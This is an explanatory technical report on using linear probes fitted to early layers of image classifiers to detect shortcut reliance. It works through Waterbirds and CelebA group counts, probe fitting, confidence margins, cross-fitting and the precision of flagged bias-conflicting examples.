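# Early-layer linear probes as a test for shortcut reliance in neural networks

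## What are shortcuts and linear probes?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the values computed inside a neural network to find out what information those values contain. A probe fitted to one of the network's first layers, and trained to predict the same labels as the network, may also serve as a test for shortcuts, which are patterns that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues proposed this use in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) and called such a probe an early readout.

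### Layers and activations

A neural network that classifies images passes a picture's pixel values through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that picture. The last layer computes one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Layers near the pixels are called early layers, and those near the output are called late layers.

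During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights of all the layers in small steps to raise the probability the network assigns to the correct labels of the training images. This procedure doesn't specify which property of an image the network should use to predict the label.

### Shortcuts and core features

A network can learn to produce correct labels in a way its designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from across the field. One network classified cows well when they stood on grass but not when they stood elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos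 and colleagues also built a toy example in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

One definition of a shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A test set made by randomly splitting the available data cannot expose such a rule, because the misleading pattern is present in both the training and test sets. The word can also mean the feature behind the rule, and this report uses it in that sense. A shortcut is then a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people intend to use the model, while a core feature predicts the label in both. Many papers call a shortcut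 a "spurious feature" or "bias attribute".

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. The background is either water, meaning ocean or a natural lake, or land, meaning bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background is a shortcut and the bird itself is the core feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), list the size of each group:

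| Bird | Background | Training images | Background points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | the true label |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | the true label |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | the wrong label |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | the wrong label |

The last column divides the images into two kinds, whose usual names come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the shortcut classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting otherwise. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 4,555 are bias-aligned and 240 are bias-conflicting. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on the training set and misclassify all 240 bias-conflicting images.

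Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value that the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It fitted the training images perfectly in all four groups, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and 60.0% on the worst group. A background-only classifier would have scored zero on that group, so the network evidently used some information from the bird too. Reliance on a shortcut is therefore a matter of degree. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

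A second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to say whether the person is blond, and the shortcut is gender. The 162,770 training images show 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men.

Several papers mix up the group names. An appendix table in Tiwari and colleagues lists waterbirds on water as the largest group in the Waterbirds training set, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) also counts 3,498 images in this group. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, which matches only the counts in the table above. Tiwari and colleagues also seem to have swapped blond and non-blond women in CelebA. In a later blog post, *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (2024),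 Tiwari and Shenoy write that models typically do worst on non-blond women, but in the 2023 paper's results, every model in the breakdown has its lowest accuracy on blond men.

### Why networks take the easy feature

A misleading correlation in the training data does not always reduce a network's accuracy. Nam and colleagues trained a network to name handwritten digits that nearly always came in their own colour. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, it scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, it scored 99.97%, practically the same as without the bias. The correlation was equally strong in both directions, so the difference must arise because colour is easier to learn than shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*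 (2026) reports one measure of how prominent colour is in such images. In a two-class version of the task, colour alone accounted for about a quarter of the pixel variance.

Simplicity bias is the general tendency of trained networks to use features that are easy to extract instead of harder ones that predict as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. In one of their artificial datasets, the simplest feature permitted 95% accuracy and each of the complex ones permitted 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95%, although networks of the same kind reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. In another experiment, they stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a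 photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks responded only to the digit, and swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged. The effect may be less absolute than these results suggest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applied a spectral analysis, which treats the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features, to the digit-and-photograph task and found that networks generally do learn the photograph. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), argue that the amount of data also matters, because a complex feature needs a longer description and its better fit outweighs this only when there are enough examples.

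### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a general instrument for looking inside a network, and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. To make one, a researcher runs labelled images through the network, records the activations *h* of a single layer, and fits a classifier of the form

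softmax(*W h* + *b*),

where *W* holds one row of weights per class and *b* one constant per class. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, this amounts to a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold. The labels can be those of the network's own task or of anything else, so one could fit a probe for the background just as well as for the bird.

The probe is kept linear so that its accuracy describes the layer. A large nonlinear classifier could learn to recognise birds by itself, even from raw pixels, so a high score would reveal little about what the network had done by that layer. A linear probe adds no nonlinear computation of its own, as *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out, so it measures linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary in the space of activations divides the classes. Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear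 probes. Fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution, and a low score is unlikely to come from bad luck in training the probe.

Some early layers produce millions of numbers per image, and with that many inputs even a linear classifier can memorise its training examples. Alain and Bengio therefore averaged the activations over the area of the image, or kept a fixed random subset of them. A linear probe can also score low when the information is present. In their *Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75%, but probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly,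 but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

Alain and Bengio froze the network while training the probe, so that only the probe's parameters, *W* and *b*, changed. If the probe's errors could change the layers below, training would reshape those layers to suit the probe, and the probe would then detect features that its own training had created. When the network has already finished training, freezing it also saves time, because one can compute the activations once and store them. In Alain and Bengio's set-up, reading activations from disk was about sixty times as fast as running the network again.

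Alain and Bengio's main finding was that separability rises with depth. On a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the sixteenth and last. A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it cannot add information about the picture, but it can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The code contains everything in the photograph, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, an early layer of a network trained on Waterbirds may contain all the information needed to identify the bird, in a form that no linear classifier can use.

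Two of their smaller experiments also help in interpreting probe results. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers, so a successful probe does not prove that training created the feature. In a deliberately bad 128-layer design with a connection that bypassed the first half, the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal even though the network as a whole was learning.

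Probe accuracy often rises with depth, but not always. Lee and colleagues report that in language models, probes for properties such as sentiment often do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. Worst-group accuracy can also peak before the last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), Uselis and Oh fitted linear probes to frozen networks using only the original, biased training data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% for a probe on the last layer of features and 87.1% for one on the best intermediate layer. On CelebA, the figures were 56.0% and 82.0%. Uselis and Oh needed separate validation data to choose the layer. Their results show that an additional layer does not always make a probe less dependent on the shortcut. However, the layers that did well were not the earliest, so early layers may still favour the shortcut.

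### The idea of the test

Suppose that the background is already easy to read from an early layer of a network trained on Waterbirds, but the bird is not yet. A probe fitted to the bird labels on that layer will rely mostly on the background. It will classify most of the 4,555 bias-aligned images correctly and many of the 240 bias-conflicting ones incorrectly. It may well assign a high probability to the wrong answer, because the background looks the same whichever bird is in front of it. Tiwari and colleagues therefore fit such a probe and treat its confident errors as the examples on which a shortcut is probably misleading the network. This method doesn't require anyone to label the backgrounds or know beforehand that the background is the problem.

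Experiments are needed to test whether confident early errors concentrate on bias-conflicting examples. They might be just as common on unusual images or on mislabeled ones, and LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. Determining what the errors prove is harder, because a probe can show at most that a feature is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. The network's final output may or may not depend on that feature.

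## How is the test run, step by step?

To run the test, one needs a network, its training images and their task labels. The steps are:

1. Choose several layers, from near the pixels to near the output.
2. Run every image through the network and store the activations of each chosen layer, averaged over the area of the image.
3. For each layer, fit one linear probe to the task labels while the network stays frozen.
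4. Use each probe to classify images that played no part in fitting it, and record the predicted class and the confidence margin.
5. Compare the predictions with the true labels, with the network's final output, or with both.
6. Rank the mismatches by margin and search the top of the list for a feature that they share.

Several of these steps involve choices that affect the result, and a poor choice can make the informative errors disappear.

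### Layers and activations

The layers of a ResNet are grouped into blocks, and the natural places for probes are the ends of the blocks. A bypass connection adds each block's input to its output, so activations from the middle of a block lack part of what the next block receives. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) placed probes on ResNet-18 after the first normalisation step, after the addition at the end of each block, and after the final softmax. In two other kinds of network, they found that probes scored lower just after the step that replaces negative numbers with zero than just before it. A series of probes should therefore use the same point in every layer, or its results will rise and fall for reasons unrelated to depth.

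Averaging each channel over its grid keeps the probe from memorising its training images. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first stage of a standard ResNet-18 outputs 64 channels, each a grid of 56 by 56 numbers. That is 200,704 numbers per image, far more than the number of training images in Waterbirds. Averaging reduces them to 64, one per channel.

Averaging also removes most of the information about position. This does little harm in Waterbirds, where the background fills the picture, but it could hide a shortcut based on position. For example, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, with a location that depended on the class. After averaging, the patch would contribute nearly the same numbers in every class. Alain and Bengio instead used a fixed random subset of the activations, which would preserve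 the patch's position.

While recording activations, the experimenter should switch off random cropping, dropout (which randomly zeroes activations during training) and anything else that makes an image's activations vary between runs.

### Fitting the probes

Each layer's probe has its own weights *W* and constants *b*, which an optimiser adjusts to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe assigns to the true label. If the network is still training, the programmer inserts a stop-gradient operation to keep the probe from changing it. This operation passes the activations to the probe but blocks the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the network's weights. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a network to completion,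 froze it, and then used a separate optimiser to fit probes consisting of average pooling and one linear layer.

A nonlinear probe might identify the bird by itself and also memorise the exceptions. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover parts of speech from a language model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same as a linear one (97.3% against 97.2%) but was far better at memorising arbitrary labels (92.8% against 71.2%).

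In the original work on early readouts, Tiwari and colleagues fitted linear decoders for the diagnostic plots, which show errors and margins layer by layer. Their training method instead used nonlinear readouts, with a ResNet block on images and a two-layer network on text. The method's accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence about linear probes.

Weight decay, the usual form of regularisation, further limits a linear probe by adding a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss. A heavier penalty makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual images, but it also keeps the weights small, which pulls the predicted probabilities closer together and shrinks every margin. Margins are therefore not comparable between probes with different penalties. Even the same penalty acts differently on two layers if one has much larger activations, though rescaling every probe input to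 the same spread before fitting reduces this problem.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting a probe and found that dropout and early stopping did not reliably prevent memorisation. Weight decay, smaller training sets and limiting the rank of *W* (roughly the number of independent directions the probe can use) could work. In a two-class task, *W* has only two rows, so limiting its rank has little effect and weight decay is the practical choice.

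Settings vary widely between recent papers. *CRAFT* (2026), which probes medical models that handle images and text, uses a weak weight decay of 0.0001 and stops training after ten epochs (passes through the data) without improvement in the validation score. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which probes language models for false statements, uses a very strong regularization penalty and keeps the five layers with the best cross-validated scores. Choosing layers this way would be a mistake in a shortcut test, because it would tend to discard the early layers where the core feature is still hard to read.

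### The confidence margin

For each image, a probe outputs one probability per class. Tiwari and colleagues define the confidence margin as the largest probability minus the second largest:

*cm*(*p*) = *p*₍₁₎ − *p*₍₂₎.

If a probe on Waterbirds assigns 0.92 to landbird and 0.08 to waterbird, the margin is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs with three classes: the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). If a probe assigns 0.60 to contradiction, 0.30 to neutral and 0.10 to entailment, the margin is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. If neutral and entailment had each received 0.20, the margin would have been 0.40 with the same top probability.

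With two classes, the margin is twice the distance of either probability from 0.5. Boland and colleagues use that distance as their confidence measure, so the first example would score 0.42. Both measures rank images identically, but a threshold on the margin must be twice the equivalent threshold on the distance.

The margin does not depend on the true label, so correct predictions can have large margins too. On a biased dataset, most large margins probably belong to correct predictions. The margin therefore helps find shortcuts only when combined with a comparison that picks out the suspicious cases.

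### True label or final output

One can compare a probe's prediction with the true label or with the network's own final output. People often treat these comparisons as the same test, but they can give different answers for the same image. For a waterbird photographed on land, there are four possibilities:

| Early probe predicts | Final output | Against the true label | Against the final output |
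|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Waterbird | error | disagreement |
| Landbird | Landbird | error | agreement |
| Waterbird | Landbird | correct | disagreement |
| Waterbird | Waterbird | correct | agreement |

In the second row, the background may have misled the network all the way to its output. Only the comparison with the true label flags this image, not the comparison with the final output.

Neither comparison requires anyone to label the shortcut, but the comparison with the true label needs a task label for every image it scores. The comparison with the final output needs labels only for fitting the probes, so it can also use unlabelled images from where the network is deployed.

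Tiwari and colleagues used the true label in their diagnostic, but work on prediction depth uses the network's final output. Baldock and colleagues define prediction depth as the earliest layer at which the probe and all later probes give the network's final prediction. If five successive probes predict landbird, waterbird, landbird, landbird and landbird, and the network's output is landbird, the prediction depth is three, because the second probe is the last to disagree with the output. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true label, but they would have needed a separate rule for new images that the network gets wrong.

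Their probes were k-nearest-neighbor classifiers, not linear ones. Each predicted the most common class among the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The definition works equally well with linear probes, though the depths may differ.

The two comparisons can give the same result on the training set. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds fitted all its training images, so its final output on them always matched the true label. The comparisons can differ on new images, and on training images the network has not yet learned.

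### When in training to probe

Tiwari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch before fitting the diagnostic probes. There is some theoretical support for testing this early. Yang and Dziugaite (2023) proved in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that, in the setting they analysed, the network's output early in training is enough to separate the examples that have spurious features.

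Timing matters most for methods that rely on the network's final errors. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) collects the training images that a first network misclassifies and gives them extra weight when training a second one. If the first network trains for too long, it may fit every training image and leave no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the second network did well on its worst group when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and less well after much shorter or longer training. An early-layer probe with few inputs and a reasonable penalty is less sensitive to timing, because it usually cannot fit every image even if the full network can.

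Murali and colleagues followed prediction depth through training on chest X-rays. After one epoch, many images had depths at layers 4, 40 or 88 of a 121-layer network. The groups at layers 4 and 40, which they attribute to shortcuts, stayed nearly the same size for the rest of training. The group at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images. In all their experiments, the shortcut was visible within two epochs. They also had to allow for images with no defined depth, because a partly trained network's probes often give probabilities close to 0.5.

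A network probed after one epoch is not the one that will be deployed. Its final output is also still poor, so disagreement between the probe and that output is hard to interpret. It is easy to save copies of the network after the first and second epochs and at the end of training, and probing all of them shows whether an early finding lasts.

### Scoring images that the probe has not seen

If a probe scores the images it was fitted to, it may reproduce labels it has memorised. It would then classify the bias-conflicting images correctly, and they would be left off the list. Baldock and colleagues found an extreme case on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier on the output of the first convolution in the network VGG16 classified every training image correctly. That layer outputs 64 channels of 32 by 32 numbers, which gives the classifier 65,536 inputs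 per image, while the dataset has only 50,000 training images. They therefore also fitted the classifier to a random half of the images and scored the other half.

Cross-fitting extends this idea so that every image gets a score. With five folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the training images at random into five equal parts, keeping the proportion of each class the same in every part.
2. Fit a probe to parts 2 to 5 and use it to score part 1.
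3. Repeat with each of the other parts held out.
4. Combine the five sets of scores.

Every image then has a prediction from a probe fitted without its label. scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.cross_val_predict* does all of this in one call. cleanlab's *Computing Out-of-Sample Predicted Probabilities with Cross-Validation* recommends keeping the class proportions equal across folds, which matters most for rare classes. If a class is missing when a probe is fitted, the function fills in a probability of zero for it.

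Even when the probe is cross-fitted, the activations it reads are influenced by the held-out images' labels, because the network was trained on them. Removing this influence requires retraining the whole network for each fold. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) does this in a comparison on CIFAR, with four extra training runs of about six minutes each, but a large network could require too much compute. Retraining is probably unnecessary for early layers, since Baldock and colleagues conclude that memorisation happens mostly in later ones.

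In their training method, Tiwari and colleagues fitted the readout to the training set at the end of each epoch and then scored the same images with it, without cross-fitting. They fitted it for only one pass through the data, which leaves less opportunity for memorisation.

### Calibration and thresholds

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 should be correct. Probes are often overconfident, especially when the penalty on their weights is light. A common correction is to divide the scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. This changes the margins, and it can also change their ranking when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two.

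Calibration doesn't remove the confident errors, because a probe can be calibrated on biased data and still follow the shortcut. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe on Waterbirds uses only the background. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds, so the probe would give each of them a 0.984 probability of landbird. Of the 1,241 with a water background, 1,057 show waterbirds, so it would give each of those a 0.852 probability of waterbird. It would misclassify all 240 bias-conflicting images, with a margin of 0.97 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.70 for the 184 landbirds on water. A researcher who flagged only errors with margins above 0.8 would miss all the landbirds on water, although the same shortcut causes the errors in both groups.

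A separate threshold for each class solves this. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets the threshold for a class at the average probability that a classifier assigns to it among the examples carrying that label. For the imaginary probe, the thresholds are 0.94 for landbird and 0.81 for waterbird. The probe gives a waterbird on land a landbird probability of 0.984 and a landbird on water a waterbird probability of 0.852, so both exceed the thresholds. The rule flags exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images. A real probe's results would be less tidy, but the example shows why one should at least rank the errors separately for each predicted class.

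### Inspecting the flagged images

Comparing the flagged images with two other sets helps show what they have in common. For example, if the flagged images are labelled waterbird but the probe confidently predicts landbird, the first comparison set is the landbirds that the probe classifies correctly and confidently. A shortcut should appear in both the flagged images and this set. The second comparison set is the correctly classified waterbirds, where the shortcut should be absent or have its other value. In this example, the viewer would notice trees behind the flagged birds and the correctly classified landbirds, and water behind the correctly classified waterbirds.

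Software can help when there are many images. *FACTS* (2023) first trains a network to follow the correlation more strongly, then groups images by the similarity of their activations. The training makes each group coherent enough for a person to recognise. *Say My Name* (2024) generates text descriptions of images and extracts recurring keywords. Murali and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most influence a prediction. For a network trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the maps for early layers highlighted chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition.

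They then checked that suspicion by labelling the drains. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without one. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one. Such checks are important because people readily see patterns in a small set of pictures.

Some flagged images will have the wrong label, so the first step is to check the label. Northcutt and colleagues developed their thresholds to find labelling mistakes, which also show up as confident disagreement with the label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, found that when a model's prediction differed from a test page's label, the label was wrong or doubtful 38% to 53% of the time. The share may differ for this test, because the audit used final predictions rather than early-layer ones and the dataset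 has an unusually high share of bad labels (11.8%).

### Recall and precision

On a benchmark such as Waterbirds, where the background of every image is known, one can measure how well the flagged set matches the bias-conflicting images. Recall is the share of bias-conflicting images that the test flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are bias-conflicting. For example, if the training set contains 240 bias-conflicting images and a probe flags 600 images, of which 180 are bias-conflicting, recall is 180/240 = 75% and precision is 180/600 = 30%.

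Precision depends heavily on how rare the bias-conflicting images are. They make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so flagging images at random would give a precision of about 5%. Liu and colleagues divide precision by this base rate and call the result enrichment, which is about six in the example. Recall alone can mislead because flagging every image would bring it to 100%, so it is more informative to lower the margin threshold step by step and report both recall and precision at each point.

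Enrichment is worth computing for every group, including the bias-aligned ones. Among the final-output errors that Liu and colleagues collected on Waterbirds, waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common as in the training data, even though their background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Their recall and precision figures cover only the worst group, the 56 waterbirds on land, so they can't be compared directly with figures for all 240 bias-conflicting images.

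## Do confident early errors fall on the examples where the shortcut misleads?

The main evidence comes from the experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues introduced early readouts. They trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one epoch, fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the bird labels, and counted the errors in each group. Probes on the early layers misclassified close to 100% of the images in the minority groups. This share was lower in later layers and fell sharply at the last one. A second network, trained on CelebA, showed the same pattern.

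Among misclassified images, the average confidence margin was clearly higher for those in the minority groups than for the rest, and the gap was larger in the earlier layers.

In the paper, "minority group" and "worst group" both mean a bias-conflicting group. Tiwari and Shenoy's later blog post describes the errors less precisely, as more common on examples that contain spurious features. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background, and every image has one, so this description doesn't distinguish the bias-conflicting images from the rest.

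### How many of the errors are false alarms?

A probe that makes many mistakes can easily reach high recall. Tiwari and colleagues report that errors alone identified the worst group with a precision of only about 10–20%, which is why they turned to the margin. They don't say which dataset this range describes. If it applied to Waterbirds, finding nearly all of the 240 bias-conflicting images would mean flagging roughly 1,200 to 2,400 of the 4,795 training images, of which 960 to 2,160 would be bias-aligned. That precision would still be two to four times what random flagging would achieve.

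A formula from Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, helps to explain why precision is so fragile. Let ρ be the share of bias-aligned images and ε the probability that a two-class classifier departs from the answer the shortcut gives. The classifier then misclassifies a fraction ε of the bias-aligned images and 1 − ε of the bias-conflicting ones, so the precision of its errors is

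(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95, precision is 72% when ε = 0.02 but only about 20% when ε = 0.17. There are nineteen bias-aligned images for every bias-conflicting one, so even with a modest error rate, the bias-aligned images make up most of the errors.

The formula also makes the reported Waterbirds figures look odd. At ε = 0.17, recall would be 83% rather than nearly 100%, because a probe that often misclassifies the background should classify some bias-conflicting images correctly by accident. A probe that made 1,200 to 2,400 errors would also be only 50–75% accurate, while always predicting "landbird" would be 77% accurate.

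The 10–20% may refer only to the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land. Full recall of that group would then require only 280 to 560 flagged images. If those also included nearly all the landbirds on water, precision for the 240 bias-conflicting images together would be 43–86%. The published figures don't show which reading is right, and the difference matters a lot to anyone planning to inspect the flagged images by eye.

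It is also unknown how much the margin improves precision. The paper gives only average margins, and two groups of errors can have different averages and still overlap heavily. As an invented example, suppose a threshold keeps 80% of the bias-conflicting errors and 30% of the others. Precision would rise from 20% to 40% if the probe had flagged 1,200 images, and from 10% to 23% if it had flagged 2,400. Calculating the real improvement would require a curve of recall and precision at every threshold.

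### Errors and margins during training

Tiwari and colleagues also followed the early readout through a full training run on Waterbirds. Its error rate was highest on the two bias-conflicting groups throughout. The margin on those errors fell gradually, and by the end of training the network's final output had similar error rates in all four groups. The curves for CelebA were similar.

These curves come from a nonlinear readout of networks trained with the distillation method that the signal was designed for. That method gives more weight to confident early errors, so it may itself have caused the falling margins. They are therefore weak evidence of what a linear probe would find in a network trained normally.

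The weights themselves give another look at the errors. An image that the readout classifies correctly has weight 1, and a misclassified image has a weight that grows with its margin, up to about 55 on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA. The mean weights by group, with the Waterbirds names corrected, were:

| Group | Training images | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 10.6 |
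| Landbird on water | 184 | 39.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49.0 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 1.3 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 2.0 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 7.8 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 19.5 |

Weights on Waterbirds cannot exceed 55, so the readout must have misclassified at least about 90% of the waterbirds on land for their mean weight to reach 49.0. The same calculation gives at least 71% for the landbirds on water.

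### Shortcuts or rare classes?

Class imbalance could also produce such errors. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so a weak probe could predict "landbird" most of the time. It would then misclassify every waterbird on land, and recall of this smallest group would be 100% even if the probe didn't use the background. But such a probe would classify landbirds on water correctly, and their high mean weight shows that the readout usually got them wrong. The background must therefore explain much of the pattern on Waterbirds. Class imbalance probably contributes too, since waterbirds on water received three times the weight of landbirds on land, although both have the expected background.

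The CelebA result is harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues treat female gender as a shortcut for "blond", which makes both blond men and non-blond women bias-conflicting. But non-blond women have a mean weight of only 2.0, so the readout evidently classified most of them correctly. Blond women have a higher mean weight, even though their gender agrees with their label. The errors seem to be concentrated among blond people, especially blond men.

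One would expect this from the image counts. Only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so a well-calibrated probe that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everybody. It would misclassify all 1,387 blond men and all 22,880 blond women, so its errors would identify blond men with a precision of only 6%. Its margin would be 0.96 for men, 98% of whom are not blond, and 0.52 for women. The errors alone would therefore mostly reveal the rare class, and only their confidence would point to gender.

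### Errors of the final output

The older alternative, used in *Just Train Twice*, is to collect the examples that a briefly trained network misclassifies at its final output. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that these errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, with a precision of 19.1%. On CelebA, they included 94.7% of the blond men, with a precision of 9.4%.

These figures cover only the worst group, but combining them with the published enrichment of each group gives the approximate composition of the whole error set on Waterbirds:

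| Group | Images among the errors | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 4 | 0.1% |

About 118 of some 257 errors are bias-conflicting, which gives a precision of 46% and a recall of 49% over both bias-conflicting groups. The final output missed most of the landbirds on water, while the early probes of Tiwari and colleagues caught almost all of them.

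This is the clearest gain from using an early layer, but it may bring many more false alarms, depending on what the 10–20% refers to. If the range covers only the 56 waterbirds on land, early errors are about as precise as the final-output errors in *Just Train Twice* and find a few more images. Either way, the two experiments differ in network size and training time, so the comparison isn't controlled. Tiwari and colleagues did compare the early layers with the last one in their own one-epoch network, but they report only recall and margins by layer. Some of the early layers' advantage in recall must arise because they make more errors of every kind.

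An early probe also has the practical advantage that it can be used without group labels. Liu and colleagues chose their settings, including when to stop training the first network, by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. When they used average accuracy instead, the retrained network's worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A method that needs group labels to work well is of limited use for discovering an unknown shortcut. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this problem in the diagnostic experiment by probing after one epoch, though they too used validation group labels to tune their training method.

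How much false alarms matter depends on how the errors are used. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in their error set with a random one from the same group, the retrained network's worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86%. It fell to 80.7% when they removed the waterbirds on water, which are false alarms because their background matches their label. For retraining, then, the mixture of groups matters more than the individual images. Low precision is a bigger problem for someone trying to identify the shortcut by looking at the flagged images.

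### Newer ways to find bias-conflicting examples

Recent methods still rely heavily on the errors of a biased network. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a network on CelebA for one epoch and uses its predictions in place of the unknown shortcut labels. Garg and colleagues' tree-shaped classifier sends the training images it gets wrong to separate "hard" branches. These branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. On skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches are associated with benign lesions, they received only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch.

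*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) keeps the biased network from memorising the exceptions by training it only on artificial images. An image generator trained on the biased data produces 1,000 of these per class. Because they mostly repeat the correlation, the network learns it and then misclassifies the real images that break it. The paper reports 89% identification accuracy on Waterbirds. If this is ordinary accuracy, the method sorts about 527 images wrongly, and at most 31% of the images it flags break the correlation. Flagging no images would score higher, at 95%.

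*Diffusing DeBias* also offers some indirect support for using confidence. It compares flagging every error with flagging only the most confident errors, those whose loss is more than three standard deviations above the mean. The threshold made little difference to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (90.8% against 90.3%), but on a dataset of faces where only 0.5% of the training images break the correlation, it raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images from 71.4% to 74.7%. Filtering by confidence seems to help most when bias-conflicting examples are very rare and false alarms would otherwise outnumber them.

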